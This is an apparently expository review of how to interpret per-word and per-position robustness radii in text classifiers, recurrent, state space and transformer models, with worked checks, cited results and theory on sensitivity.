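A small radius at one position may mean that the model depends too heavily on that word. It may also come from a loose proof, the layout of the embedding, or an edit that changed more than the tester intended. The six checks below separate these causes and catch the opposite fault, in which the model ignores a word that matters. The first check needs only numbers that many studies already have.

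### Overlapping intervals

A lower bound $l_t$ and an upper bound $u_t$ place the radius at position $t$ within an interval. Position $s$ is certainly more fragile than position $t$ only if

$$u_s < l_t$$

Suppose the true radius is between 0.04 and 0.83 for one word and between 0.07 and 1.09 for another. The first word looks more fragile because both of its bounds are lower, but its radius could be 0.8 and the other word's 0.1, so we can't rank the two from these intervals.

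Intervals this wide are realistic. For the three-layer Yelp network that Shi and colleagues tested, the smallest lower bound in a sentence averaged 0.042 and the smallest upper bound averaged 0.826. Across all positions, the lower bounds averaged 0.072 and the upper bounds 1.090. These figures summarize ten sentences rather than compare two particular words, but they show that the bounds can be too far apart to establish which word is more fragile.

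Suppose the lower bound is the same fraction of the upper bound at every position. In the three-layer Yelp network that fraction is about 7%, so one position's upper bound must be about 15 times another's before their intervals separate. In the one-layer SST network, which has the tightest $\ell_2$ bounds in that study, the fraction is 69% and a factor of 1.45 is enough. Even there, the average upper bound is only 1.18 times the smallest one, which is less than the factor needed.

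Ranking positions by their lower bounds alone hides this problem. In the three-layer SST network, the smallest lower bound is only 2% below the average, while the smallest upper bound is 16% below. The lower bounds are so close together that a slightly better verifier could easily change their order.

More searching can bring the upper bounds down, and a tighter verifier can raise the lower ones. For text, Shi and colleagues' upper bounds are exact radii for one-word replacements, so they can also rank the positions without any proof, as long as the claim is about words and not arbitrary vectors.

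### Bounds that are looser at early steps

A verifier's bounds may also be looser at some positions than at others. In a recurrent network, the bound for the last step passes through one relaxation, while the bound for the first step passes through all of them. Suppose each relaxation overstates the effect of a change by 10%. In a 14-step network where every step has the same true radius, the certified radius would be 91% of the true value at the last step and 26% at the first. The relaxations alone would make the last step look about three and a half times as robust as the first.

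La Malfa and colleagues may have run into this problem. They found that POPQORN's bounds for LSTMs increase with word position, and concluded that recurrent models are less robust to changes in the first words. They attribute this to the first word's influence on every later step, which amplifies the change. They found no such trend in convolutional networks.

A looser proof for early words would give the same results as real fragility. In a convolutional network, a change to any word passes through the same number of layers, so there is no reason for the bounds to be looser at the start. The bounds also rose in texts with padding, which suggests that position matters apart from what the words mean, but that fits both explanations too. Recurrent networks tend to forget early inputs, which should make early words harder to exploit.

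The same doubt applies to Ko and colleagues' pen strokes. Their bounds rise towards later points, and the geometry of the drawing probably explains part of that rise. Looser proofs may explain another part, but this is an inference that they did not test.

The starting point of the digit 1 had a relatively large lower bound, even though a change there passes through the most relaxations. Loose proofs can't explain this result, because a large lower bound proves that a step is robust however loose the method is. The "sensitive strokes" are less certain, since their small bounds could come from a loose method rather than real fragility.

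A researcher can test whether the trend is real by running the same attack on each stroke separately, with the same search budget, and dividing the attack distance by the certified radius. If this ratio is roughly constant along the sequence, the trend is real. If the attack distances stay level while the certified radii rise, the proof method probably produced the trend. Ko and colleagues had a suitable attack but applied it to all steps together. In those tests the ratio grew with the number of steps, which is a good reason to check it stroke by stroke.

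The attack also needs to be checked, because gradients can fade on their way back to early steps and weaken the search there. Computing exact radii for a very small network would avoid both problems.

### Balls with no words in them

For text, even an exact radius in the embedding space may be a poor measure of robustness to word changes. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) point out in *The King is Naked* that almost all vectors near a word correspond to no word in the vocabulary. A certificate may therefore not rule out any edit, and a radius may be small even if every real word nearby is harmless.

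The check is to measure the distance from the original word to its nearest neighbours. Suppose the two nearest words are 0.30 and 0.45 away, the certified radius is 0.07, and a gradient search finds a point 0.12 away that flips the prediction. The certificate doesn't cover either word, and the point that the search found doesn't correspond to a word anyone could type. Only trying actual words would show whether the position is fragile in practice.

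Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured how much this matters when one vector represents a whole sentence. They used two classifiers, one for questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and one for medical queries. They drew a cube around each sentence's vector and tried to prove that the classifier's answer stays the same throughout the cube. They then altered the sentences, for example by adding typos or dropping words, and counted how many of the resulting vectors fell inside any of the cubes.

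| Largest change per entry | Robot questions: cubes proved | Robot questions: altered sentences inside | Medical: cubes proved | Medical: altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |

The success rate was 97.86%, but the medical cubes contained only 10 of the 11,209 altered sentences. The larger cubes contain far more sentences but are almost impossible to verify. The vectors have 30 entries, so making a cube ten times as wide multiplies its volume by $10^{30}$.

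Casadio and colleagues argue that studies should always report what share of altered sentences falls inside the verified region, and I can't see a good reason not to.

 Boxes drawn around a sentence and its altered versions did better than these cubes on both measures.

Scaling can also change which word looks weakest. Suppose one word has a radius of 0.2 and a vector of length 1, and another has a radius of 0.5 and a vector of length 5. The first word has the smaller radius, but its radius is 20% of its vector's length, while the second word's is only 10%. Shi and colleagues divided their certified radii by vector length before using them to pick out important words, so their ranking may partly reflect the lengths. Ranking the words by length alone would show how much.

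Comparisons between embeddings need scaling even more. In two 50-dimensional embeddings used by La Malfa and colleagues, the largest distance between any two words was originally 0.66 in one and 10.9 in the other. A radius of 0.3 would be almost half that distance in the first and less than 3% of it in the second.

### Flips that are correct

A replacement may flip the answer because it changed what the text says, as when "good" becomes "bad". People can check for this by labeling the altered text without seeing the model's answer. If their label changes too, the model was right to change its answer.

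Xu and colleagues' raters kept the original label in 87% of judgements on news. If that rate held for all successful one-word edits on news, the success rate would fall from 82.7% to about 72%. This correction is rough because the raters saw a selected sample.

La Malfa and colleagues used this check when two methods disagreed about a word in a positive film review. The certified radii marked "many" as sensitive, but LIME, which explains a classifier's answer by fitting a simple linear model around it, did not. Replacing "many" with "worst" made the answer negative, which they took as confirmation that the word was sensitive.

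"Worst" is so negative that the model's answer might flip even if it replaced a word other than "many", and a human reader might also find the new version negative. It would help to try "worst" at other positions and to replace "many" with a neutral word such as "several". If "worst" flips the answer almost anywhere and "several" doesn't change it, the flip has more to do with "worst" than with "many".

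Another of their examples is more convincing. A classifier labeled an article about Dell leaving China's low-end consumer PC market as science and technology. Replacing "exits" with "misses" changed the predicted topic, although neither verb is strong evidence of the topic.

Counter-fitting can reduce the problem by adjusting an embedding to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. On AG News, it raised the average certified radius from 0.026 to 0.088 for a 10-dimensional embedding, but only from 0.040 to 0.043 for 50-dimensional GloVe. These figures don't measure how many antonyms remain within the radius, so people still need to label the altered texts.

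### Words that a model ignores

The opposite fault is undersensitivity, where a model keeps its answer even though the edit should change it. If "good" becomes "bad" and a sentiment classifier still answers "positive", a robustness test counts that as a success. A classifier that gives every text the same answer has an infinite robustness radius at every position.

A poor model can therefore have large radii, which is why a radius needs to be reported with the model's accuracy. One of La Malfa and colleagues' AG News classifiers, with a 5-dimensional embedding, had an average certified radius of 0.072, or 3.2% of the embedding's diameter. With 100 dimensions, the radius was 0.011, or 0.1% of the diameter. The first classifier chose the right topic out of four for only 41.4% of articles, compared with 77.9% for the second. The number of dimensions also affects the radius directly, so this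 comparison doesn't prove that the first classifier ignores important words.

Contrast sets test for undersensitivity more directly. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) make small edits to test examples, usually changing the right answer. It helps to score each original and its edited version as a pair, which counts only if the model gets both right. When the edits change the answer, a model that ignores the edited words can get half of the texts right but none of the pairs.

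La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose a definition of robustness that covers both faults. Choose a linguistic rule, such as negation, and apply it to a text to produce new texts whose right answers are known. If $p$ is the model's performance on the task and $p'$ its average performance on the new texts, the model is robust to the rule when

$$p' \ge p - \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a small tolerance. "The movie was good" might become "the movie was not good", and the model passes by changing its answer. With a $p$ of 0.90 and a $\tau$ of 0.05, an average of 0.70 on negated reviews would be a failure, even if the model withstood every synonym. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska report that models robust in the usual sense do fail on complex linguistic phenomena.

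### Edits that change several steps

Editing one word, or even one letter, can change more than one step. For example, one of Casadio and colleagues' typos changes "Are you a robot?" to "Are you a robt?". A model might read the original as five tokens: "Are", "you", "a", "robot" and "?". If "robt" isn't in its vocabulary, the model might split it into "rob" and "t". The fourth token then changes from "robot" to "rob", the fifth changes from "?" to "t", and the question mark moves to a new sixth position.

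If a misspelled replacement splits into several tokens and flips the answer, the cause could be the misspelling, the unfamiliar split or the shift in the positions of later tokens. A sign of this problem is that single-token replacements with similar meanings don't flip the answer. It can be detected before running the model by comparing the token lists of the original and changed inputs. For a one-step test, the lists should have the same length and differ at exactly one position.

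Deletions always fail this test because they shift every later word one position earlier. Putting a placeholder in the gap keeps the other words in place, although the placeholder may have its own effect. Insertions can also push words out of the input. La Malfa and colleagues' SST classifiers accept at most 25 words, so adding a word near the start of a longer text would remove the 25th. Their tests avoid this by replacing one word with one other word.

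These edits are still worth testing, since real users make typos. But the result describes the whole edit, so it shouldn't go into a per-step profile.

### What a report should state

Readers can make most of these checks themselves if a study reports the following:

- The allowed change. This could be any vector within a radius, any word in the vocabulary or only listed synonyms. For a radius, include how many real words or altered texts it contains, and for words, whether people checked the right answer.
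- The norm, and whether the radii are raw or divided by the word's length or the embedding's diameter.
- The positions tested, including whether they cover padding and punctuation, and whether each edit changed exactly one token.
- The summary used. For the three-layer Yelp network, the average certified radius is about 70% larger than the average of each sentence's smallest, so a report should say whether it gives a worst case or an average.
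- The sample size, and how the researchers chose the inputs. Shi and colleagues' main results come from ten correctly classified sentences per network. If a fault appears in none of ten randomly chosen sentences, it could still affect about a quarter of all sentences, at 95% confidence. For models that sample their answers, the report should also give the number of runs on the unchanged prompt.
- The search budget at each position, and the rule for stopping. La Malfa and colleagues capped the search at the nearest 1,000 or 10,000 replacements for each word, while their GloVe vocabulary has about 400,000 words. With the lower cap, "no flip found" covers only 0.25% of the vocabulary.

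## Which words and positions turn out fragile

Researchers who study fragile words mostly examine whether people would also consider those words important. Research on position has relied more on theorems about how much one token can affect the output, and on experiments that disturb the start or end of the input.

### Do people find the fragile words important?

Ko and colleagues trained LSTMs to classify questions by the type of answer needed, and show the $\ell_2$ bound for each word in two questions. The words with the three smallest bounds include "mountain" in the question about a location and "name" in the question classified as being about an entity. They consider this consistent with human judgement and suggest that the bounds could help distinguish important words from unimportant ones.

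Two examples are weak evidence for that. In a ten-word question, any given word has a 30% chance of being among the three smallest by luck, so this would happen in both questions 9% of the time. The 9% figure assumes that someone picked "name" and "mountain" beforehand. If readers would have accepted either of two words in each question as sensible, the chance that at least one is among the three smallest rises to 53% per question, or 28% for both questions. POPQORN's bounds are also probably looser for early words, which could put a word near the start of a question among the three smallest regardless of its meaning.

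Shi and colleagues ran a larger test on 100 random sentences from SST, where people have rated the sentiment of individual words from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). A word's importance score is its distance from the neutral rating of 2. Using a one-layer transformer, they divided each word's certified $\ell_2$ bound by the length of the word's vector, then found the words with the smallest and largest results. They compared this ranking with one based on the size of the gradient at each word and another based on the upper bound from trying every replacement word. The table gives average importance scores.

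| Ranking | Words ranked most fragile | Words ranked least fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Certified bounds | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Gradients | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Upper bounds | 0.45 | 0.24 |

The certified bounds do best in both columns, but their lead is much larger for the robust words. If the ratings are whole numbers and each sentence supplies one word, an average of 0.01 means that at most one of the 100 words carried any sentiment, while the gradients' average of 0.40 means that at least 20 did.

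By the same arithmetic, an average of 0.57 for the most fragile word in each sentence means that at most 57 of these words carried any sentiment, and people had rated at least 43 of them neutral. Some sentences may contain no strong word, so comparing 0.57 with the average score of the strongest word in each sentence would show how close it comes to the best possible result.

Shi and colleagues also list the words picked from ten Yelp reviews. The most fragile words under the certified bounds included "terrible", "great", "best", "slow", "perfect" and "diner", and the least fragile were mostly full stops and "the". The gradients gave the same most fragile word as the certified bounds in seven of the ten reviews. The upper bounds gave some odd results, including "we", "and", "this" and a full stop.

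The upper bounds probably do worse because they depend on which words are nearby in the embedding. If a strongly negative word lies near the full stop, the full stop gets a small upper bound even when it contributes nothing to the prediction.

The radii's advantage over gradients may come more from dividing by vector length than from the proofs. In a linear model, the $\ell_2$ radius at a word is the margin divided by the size of the gradient at that word, so radii and gradients rank the words identically. Dividing each radius by the length of the word's vector can then change the ranking by radius, while the ranking by gradient stays the same.

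Shi and colleagues describe this division only for the certified bounds. A fairer comparison would multiply each gradient by the length of the word's vector. Their transformer isn't linear, so the division may not explain the whole difference, and nobody can tell from the published scores how much it does explain.

### Importance or fault?

A small radius at a word shows that the model's answer depends heavily on that word, but not whether it should. A sentiment classifier ought to have a small radius at "terrible", while a small radius at "diner" looks more like a fault, since a diner can be good or bad.

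Replacing "mountain" with "city" in "Which mountain is the most famous in Japan?" leaves a question about a location, but replacing it with "singer" makes it a question about a person. A classifier that changes its answer for "singer" but not for "city" is using the word properly. One that changes its answer for "city" probably relies too much on particular words. Both could have the same radius at "mountain", because the radius gives the distance to the nearest flip but not which replacement causes it.

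POPQORN can compute a separate bound for each rival class, and the usual bound is the smallest of these. For each word, an engineer could find the rival class with the smallest bound, then replace the word with real words that should lead to that class and with others that shouldn't.

The most direct evidence is still whether people's own label for the altered text changes along with the model's answer.

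Testing the same word in many texts also helps. Adding "Linux", one of the high-$\kappa$ words that Xu and colleagues found, could make a classifier label reports on unrelated subjects as technology news, which is hard to justify. The pivot words in language models' reasoning are less clear, because deleting some of them may have changed the output only where the model was already close to evenly split.

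Near ties affect classifiers too. In a linear model, halving the margin halves every radius in the text, so a text that the model classifies by a narrow margin will have small radii everywhere. These small radii reflect the text as a whole more than any single word, so it makes sense to look for suspicious words by comparing radii within the same text.

Sentiment ratings can also mislead, because a word like "not" may be close to neutral by itself but can reverse the meaning of a review. So some of the 43 or more neutral words in Shi and colleagues' test may be important, and others may reflect faults in the model. Telling them apart would require reading the sentences.

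### Recency in state space models

Some of the differences between positions come from the geometry of the drawing in pen-stroke data, and from how the network samples frames in video. In models that read long texts, the architecture can give some positions more weight.

State space models are a recent alternative to transformers, and Mamba is the best known. Like a recurrent network, a state space model reads one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. At step $t$, it updates the memory $h_t$ and computes an output $y_t$:

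$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, b_t(x_t), \qquad y_t = c_t(h_t)$$

$A_t$ determines how much of the old memory the model keeps, and $\Delta_t$ determines how much of the new token it adds. In Mamba, both depend on the current token, so the model can keep some information for longer.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, define the influence of token $s$ on output $t$ as the size of the derivative $\partial y_t / \partial x_s$, which is the rate at which the output changes as the token changes. They prove that in one layer

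$$\left| \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s} \right| \le C \, A_{\max}^{\,t-s}$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest survival factor at any step and $C$ doesn't depend on the positions. The influence therefore falls at least exponentially with distance.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The inputs come from a closed and bounded set.
- The functions that compute $A_t$, $b_t$, $c_t$ and $\Delta_t$ are smooth enough to have continuous derivatives.
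- $A_t$ is diagonal, with every diagonal entry strictly between 0 and 1.

The first two are easy to satisfy. The third holds for Mamba and many related models, but not for the original form of linear attention, where the survival factor is exactly 1.

In the proof, the memory is a sum of contributions from all the tokens so far. Token $s$ adds its own contribution and changes how much of the earlier memory survives step $s$. Each of the $t - s$ later steps then multiplies both effects by a factor of at most $A_{\max}$.

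The theorem also gives a lower bound on the per-step radius. Suppose a one-layer model computes its margin $g$ at the last step, $T$. A change of size $\varepsilon$ at step $s$ can reduce the margin by at most $\varepsilon\, C A_{\max}^{T-s}$, so

$$r_s \ge \frac{g}{C \, A_{\max}^{\,T-s}}$$

as long as the changed input stays within the allowed range. With an $A_{\max}$ of 0.9, this bound grows by a factor of 2.9 for every ten steps further from the end. It doesn't follow that late steps are fragile, only that sufficiently early ones are robust.

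How early depends on $A_{\max}$. At 0.9, about 0.003% remains after 100 steps. At 0.999, 90% remains after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. One part of $C$ also grows without limit as $A_{\max}$ approaches 1. A model with even one memory entry that fades very slowly can therefore satisfy the theorem and still retain information from many steps earlier.

Trained models do show the decay, however. Wang and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the influence against distance for Mamba models of several sizes and found roughly straight lines, consistent with exponential decay. The lines appeared both before and after training, so the pattern doesn't come only from the training text.

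They also tested recall by hiding a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Madrid", in a long document and asking about it. A Mamba model with 7 billion parameters found the statement more often when it was near the end. The position made little difference for Mistral-7B, a transformer.

A further test used small Mamba models trained to recall values paired with keys. With 256 pairs, a two-layer model was 36.0% accurate. Fixing one survival factor at 1, so that one memory entry never faded, raised accuracy to 56.4%, whereas fixing one at 0 gave 36.6%. This is good evidence that the decay causes at least some of the forgetting.

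### Noise at the start and at the end

To see whether recency affects robustness, Wang and colleagues trained small three-layer networks to classify clean photographs into ten classes. They fed in each photograph row by row as a sequence of 1,024 pixels, with a token for the answer at the end. They then replaced blocks of pixels with random noise, where a block of 32 is one row. The table shows accuracy; guessing would give 0.1. H3 and RWKV are two other models that meet the theorem's assumptions.

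| | No noise | First 10 | Last 10 | First 32 | Middle 32 | Last 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.674 | 0.664 | 0.348 | 0.658 | 0.515 | 0.126 |
| RWKV | 0.474 | 0.470 | 0.194 | 0.466 | 0.405 | 0.150 |
| H3 | 0.654 | 0.654 | 0.629 | 0.654 | 0.603 | 0.569 |
| Transformer | 0.580 | 0.500 | 0.571 | 0.447 | 0.498 | 0.535 |

Noise in the last row of the image reduced Mamba's accuracy almost to chance, while noise in the first row had little effect. The bottom row of a photograph usually contains little of the main subject, so the difference is unlikely to arise because those pixels matter more. The transformer lost more accuracy from noise in the first row than in the last.

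The middle row complicates the explanation. It lies about 500 steps before the answer token, yet noise there lowered Mamba's score by 16 percentage points. If $A_{\max}$ were 0.9, nothing from that far back could have a visible effect, so some of the survival factors must be much closer to 1. The middle row probably also shows more of the subject than the top row, which would make it more important in any model.

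The theorem also does not predict how severe the problem will be. H3 lost 9 points from noise in the last row, and Mamba lost 55. A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, but replacing pixels with noise is a large one. Mamba's survival factors depend on the input, so the noise may also have changed how much of the earlier image the model retained.

This experiment doesn't provide a per-step radius for any position, because it changed blocks of image tokens instead of single steps, and random noise measures an average effect instead of the smallest change that alters the output. For the transformer, the first few tokens may be the place to look for such a radius, since they seem to account for much of the damage. Noise in the first 10 pixels lowered its accuracy by 8 points, and noise in the first 32 lowered it by 13. The difference between noise at the start and noise at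 the end disappears for large blocks. With noise in a quarter of the image, the transformer's accuracy was 0.263 when the noise came first and 0.249 when it came last.

Deliberate changes can do more harm than random noise. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that state space image classifiers with ordinary training have almost no robustness to deliberate changes across the whole input. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) reports that short inserted phrases can make Mamba models lose information from earlier text, while the pure transformers tested did not collapse.

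### Influence on all later outputs

Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, measured influence in three Mamba language models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Where Wang and colleagues look at the effect on one output, Mabrok and Zafari add up a token's effects on its own output and every later one:

$$I_k = \sum_{j=k}^{L} \left\| \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_k} \right\|$$

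Content words scored higher than function words such as "the" and "of". The difference was 15–20% in the larger model trained on a filtered dataset. Mabrok and Zafari report the same pattern in all three models in their results section, but attribute it only to the larger one trained on filtered data in their abstract.

Mabrok and Zafari's findings on position seem to conflict. Prompts with the key information at the end had the highest average scores, for example 282 compared with 254 when it came at the start. They conclude that Mamba favours recent tokens and recommend putting critical instructions last. But they also found that prompt tokens scored higher than the tokens the model generated afterwards.

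The sum helps explain the second result. In a sequence of 50 tokens, the first token's score has 50 terms and the last token's has one, which favours early tokens even if each effect fades quickly. The first result compares averages over whole prompts with different wording, so it doesn't show that the tokens at the end were the influential ones. A better test of the advice would be to move the same sentence from the start of a prompt to the end and measure that sentence's effect on the answer.

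### One symbol in a transformer

In a transformer, every position can draw directly on every earlier one, so a token's influence doesn't have to fade with distance. Theorists have instead studied how that influence changes as the input gets longer and more tokens compete with each other.

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) begins with "hard" attention, where each head attends only to the position with the highest score. Hahn proved that fixing a well-chosen 10% of the symbols in a long enough input can make the output depend on at most $c$ of the others, where $c$ doesn't grow with the input's length. The same holds for any percentage above zero. The proof goes layer by layer, fixing symbols that draw the heads' attention away from nearly all the others.

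A transformer of this kind therefore can't compute parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Changing any bit changes the right answer, but on some long inputs most bits have no effect on the transformer's output. Those positions have an infinite radius in the per-step profile, when they should all be fragile.

Transformers can be fragile at every position of an input. Hahn gives the example of checking whether a string consists entirely of ones, which a hard-attention transformer can do with a head that attends to a zero if there is one. If the input is all ones, changing any single symbol correctly flips the answer. The theorem rules out some tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular input is robust.

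Real transformers use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) restates an earlier result that, in a softmax transformer without layer normalization, changing one of $n$ symbols changes the output at any other position by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

It is easy to see why in a single layer. If every attention score lies between $-B$ and $B$, no position can receive a weight of more than

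$$\frac{e^{B}}{n e^{-B}} = \frac{e^{2B}}{n}$$

When $B$ is 1 and the input has 1,000 tokens, the limit is 0.7%. When $B$ is 5, the limit is above 100% at that length, and it doesn't restrict the weights until the input is longer than about 22,000 tokens. The result is about very long inputs, and how long they must be depends on how large the scores can get.

Hahn and Rofin point out that the $1/n$ result underestimates real transformers. It implies that transformers should struggle to learn even to report the first symbol of a string, because that symbol's influence shrinks as the string grows, but transformers learn this task well.

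Two ways around the limit are known. One is to let the attention scores grow with the length of the input. In an input of $n = 1{,}000$ tokens, the first symbol gets 99.9% of the weight if its score is $2 \ln n$ higher than all the others. The other is layer normalization, which divides by the standard deviation of a vector's entries. If one symbol causes differences of about $1/n$ between entries that are otherwise equal, the standard deviation is also about $1/n$, so after the division the differences no longer shrink as $n$ grows.

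Shi and colleagues removed the division from layer normalization in the transformers they certified because it made their bounds much too loose. That division can restore a single token's influence, but it also makes the influence hard to bound. The networks with the best certificates may therefore also be ones in which changing a single word has less effect.

### How many positions can be fragile

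Hahn and Rofin offer a different explanation for what transformers learn, based on average sensitivity. For a function that answers yes or no, this is the number of positions where changing one symbol flips the answer, averaged over all strings of the same length. For a single string, the count is the number of fragile positions in its yes-or-no profile.

| Task on 101 bits | Average number of fragile positions |
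|---|---|
| Is the number of ones even? | 101 |
| Are most of the bits ones? | about 8 |
| Is the first bit a one? | 1 |

The second row averages over very different strings. If a string has 51 ones and 50 zeros, changing any of the 51 ones flips the answer, but if it has 70 ones, no single change does.

Hahn and Rofin prove that when a transformer's output is sensitive to a large share of a long input, tiny changes to its weights will substantially change its predictions. Such transformers exist, but networks with almost the same weights compute much less sensitive functions. Training is therefore unlikely to produce highly sensitive transformers, and tends to produce ones with few fragile positions.

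A function with low average sensitivity can still have a fragile position in every input. For example, reporting the first bit of a string has an average sensitivity of only 1, but changing that bit always flips the answer. The theorem also averages over random bit strings, which lack the repetition and structure of language.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, study the opposite fault, undersensitivity, in the kind of transformer used in most large language models. They prove that certain different inputs can produce almost the same internal vector at the last token, which the model uses to predict the next one. This could happen in counting, for instance, because averaging 200 identical vectors gives the same result as averaging 201, so a model that does this can't tell the two inputs apart unless it also uses the vectors' positions. They also show that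 these models can lose sensitivity to specific tokens.

### Comparing the theory with measurements

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 partly support the theory, but its $1/n$ limit applies equally to every position and so misses the effect of position. In Pythia, a family of transformer language models, Wang and colleagues found that tokens at the start and end of the text influenced the last output most and those in the middle least. In Mamba, the influential tokens were concentrated near the end. The weak influence of Pythia's middle tokens fits Barbero and colleagues' finding that some tokens lose their influence. The strong influence of its first tokens agrees with the noise experiment, where damage to the first pixels affected the transformer most.

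Even this pattern may not apply to all transformers. Liu and Chu (2026) found that the positions where token swaps had the most effect differed between models.

Other results from 2026 show that one word can still have a large effect. Jiang and colleagues changed nearly a quarter of Qwen-3.5-4B's answers to school maths problems by suppressing one influential prompt word, although a typical word would presumably have less effect. This result fits the view that a few positions are fragile better than the view that every word has negligible influence. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's finding also supports the first view, since irrelevant text placed before a question sharply changed the predictions on only a small fraction of questions.

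None of these results refutes the $1/n$ limit, because it excludes layer normalization and doesn't specify the size of the effect at any given length. The greater robustness of longer texts doesn't confirm the limit either, because La Malfa and colleagues saw the same trend in convolutional networks and LSTMs, which have no self-attention.

A better test would put the same question into prompts of increasing length, padded with neutral text, and change the same word each time. The question would have to stay at the same relative position in the prompt, so that effects of position weren't mistaken for effects of length. If the word's effect on the margin halves whenever the prompt doubles in length, the $1/n$ limit describes real models better than its assumptions suggest. If the effect stays about the same, attention stays concentrated on the word however much text surrounds it.
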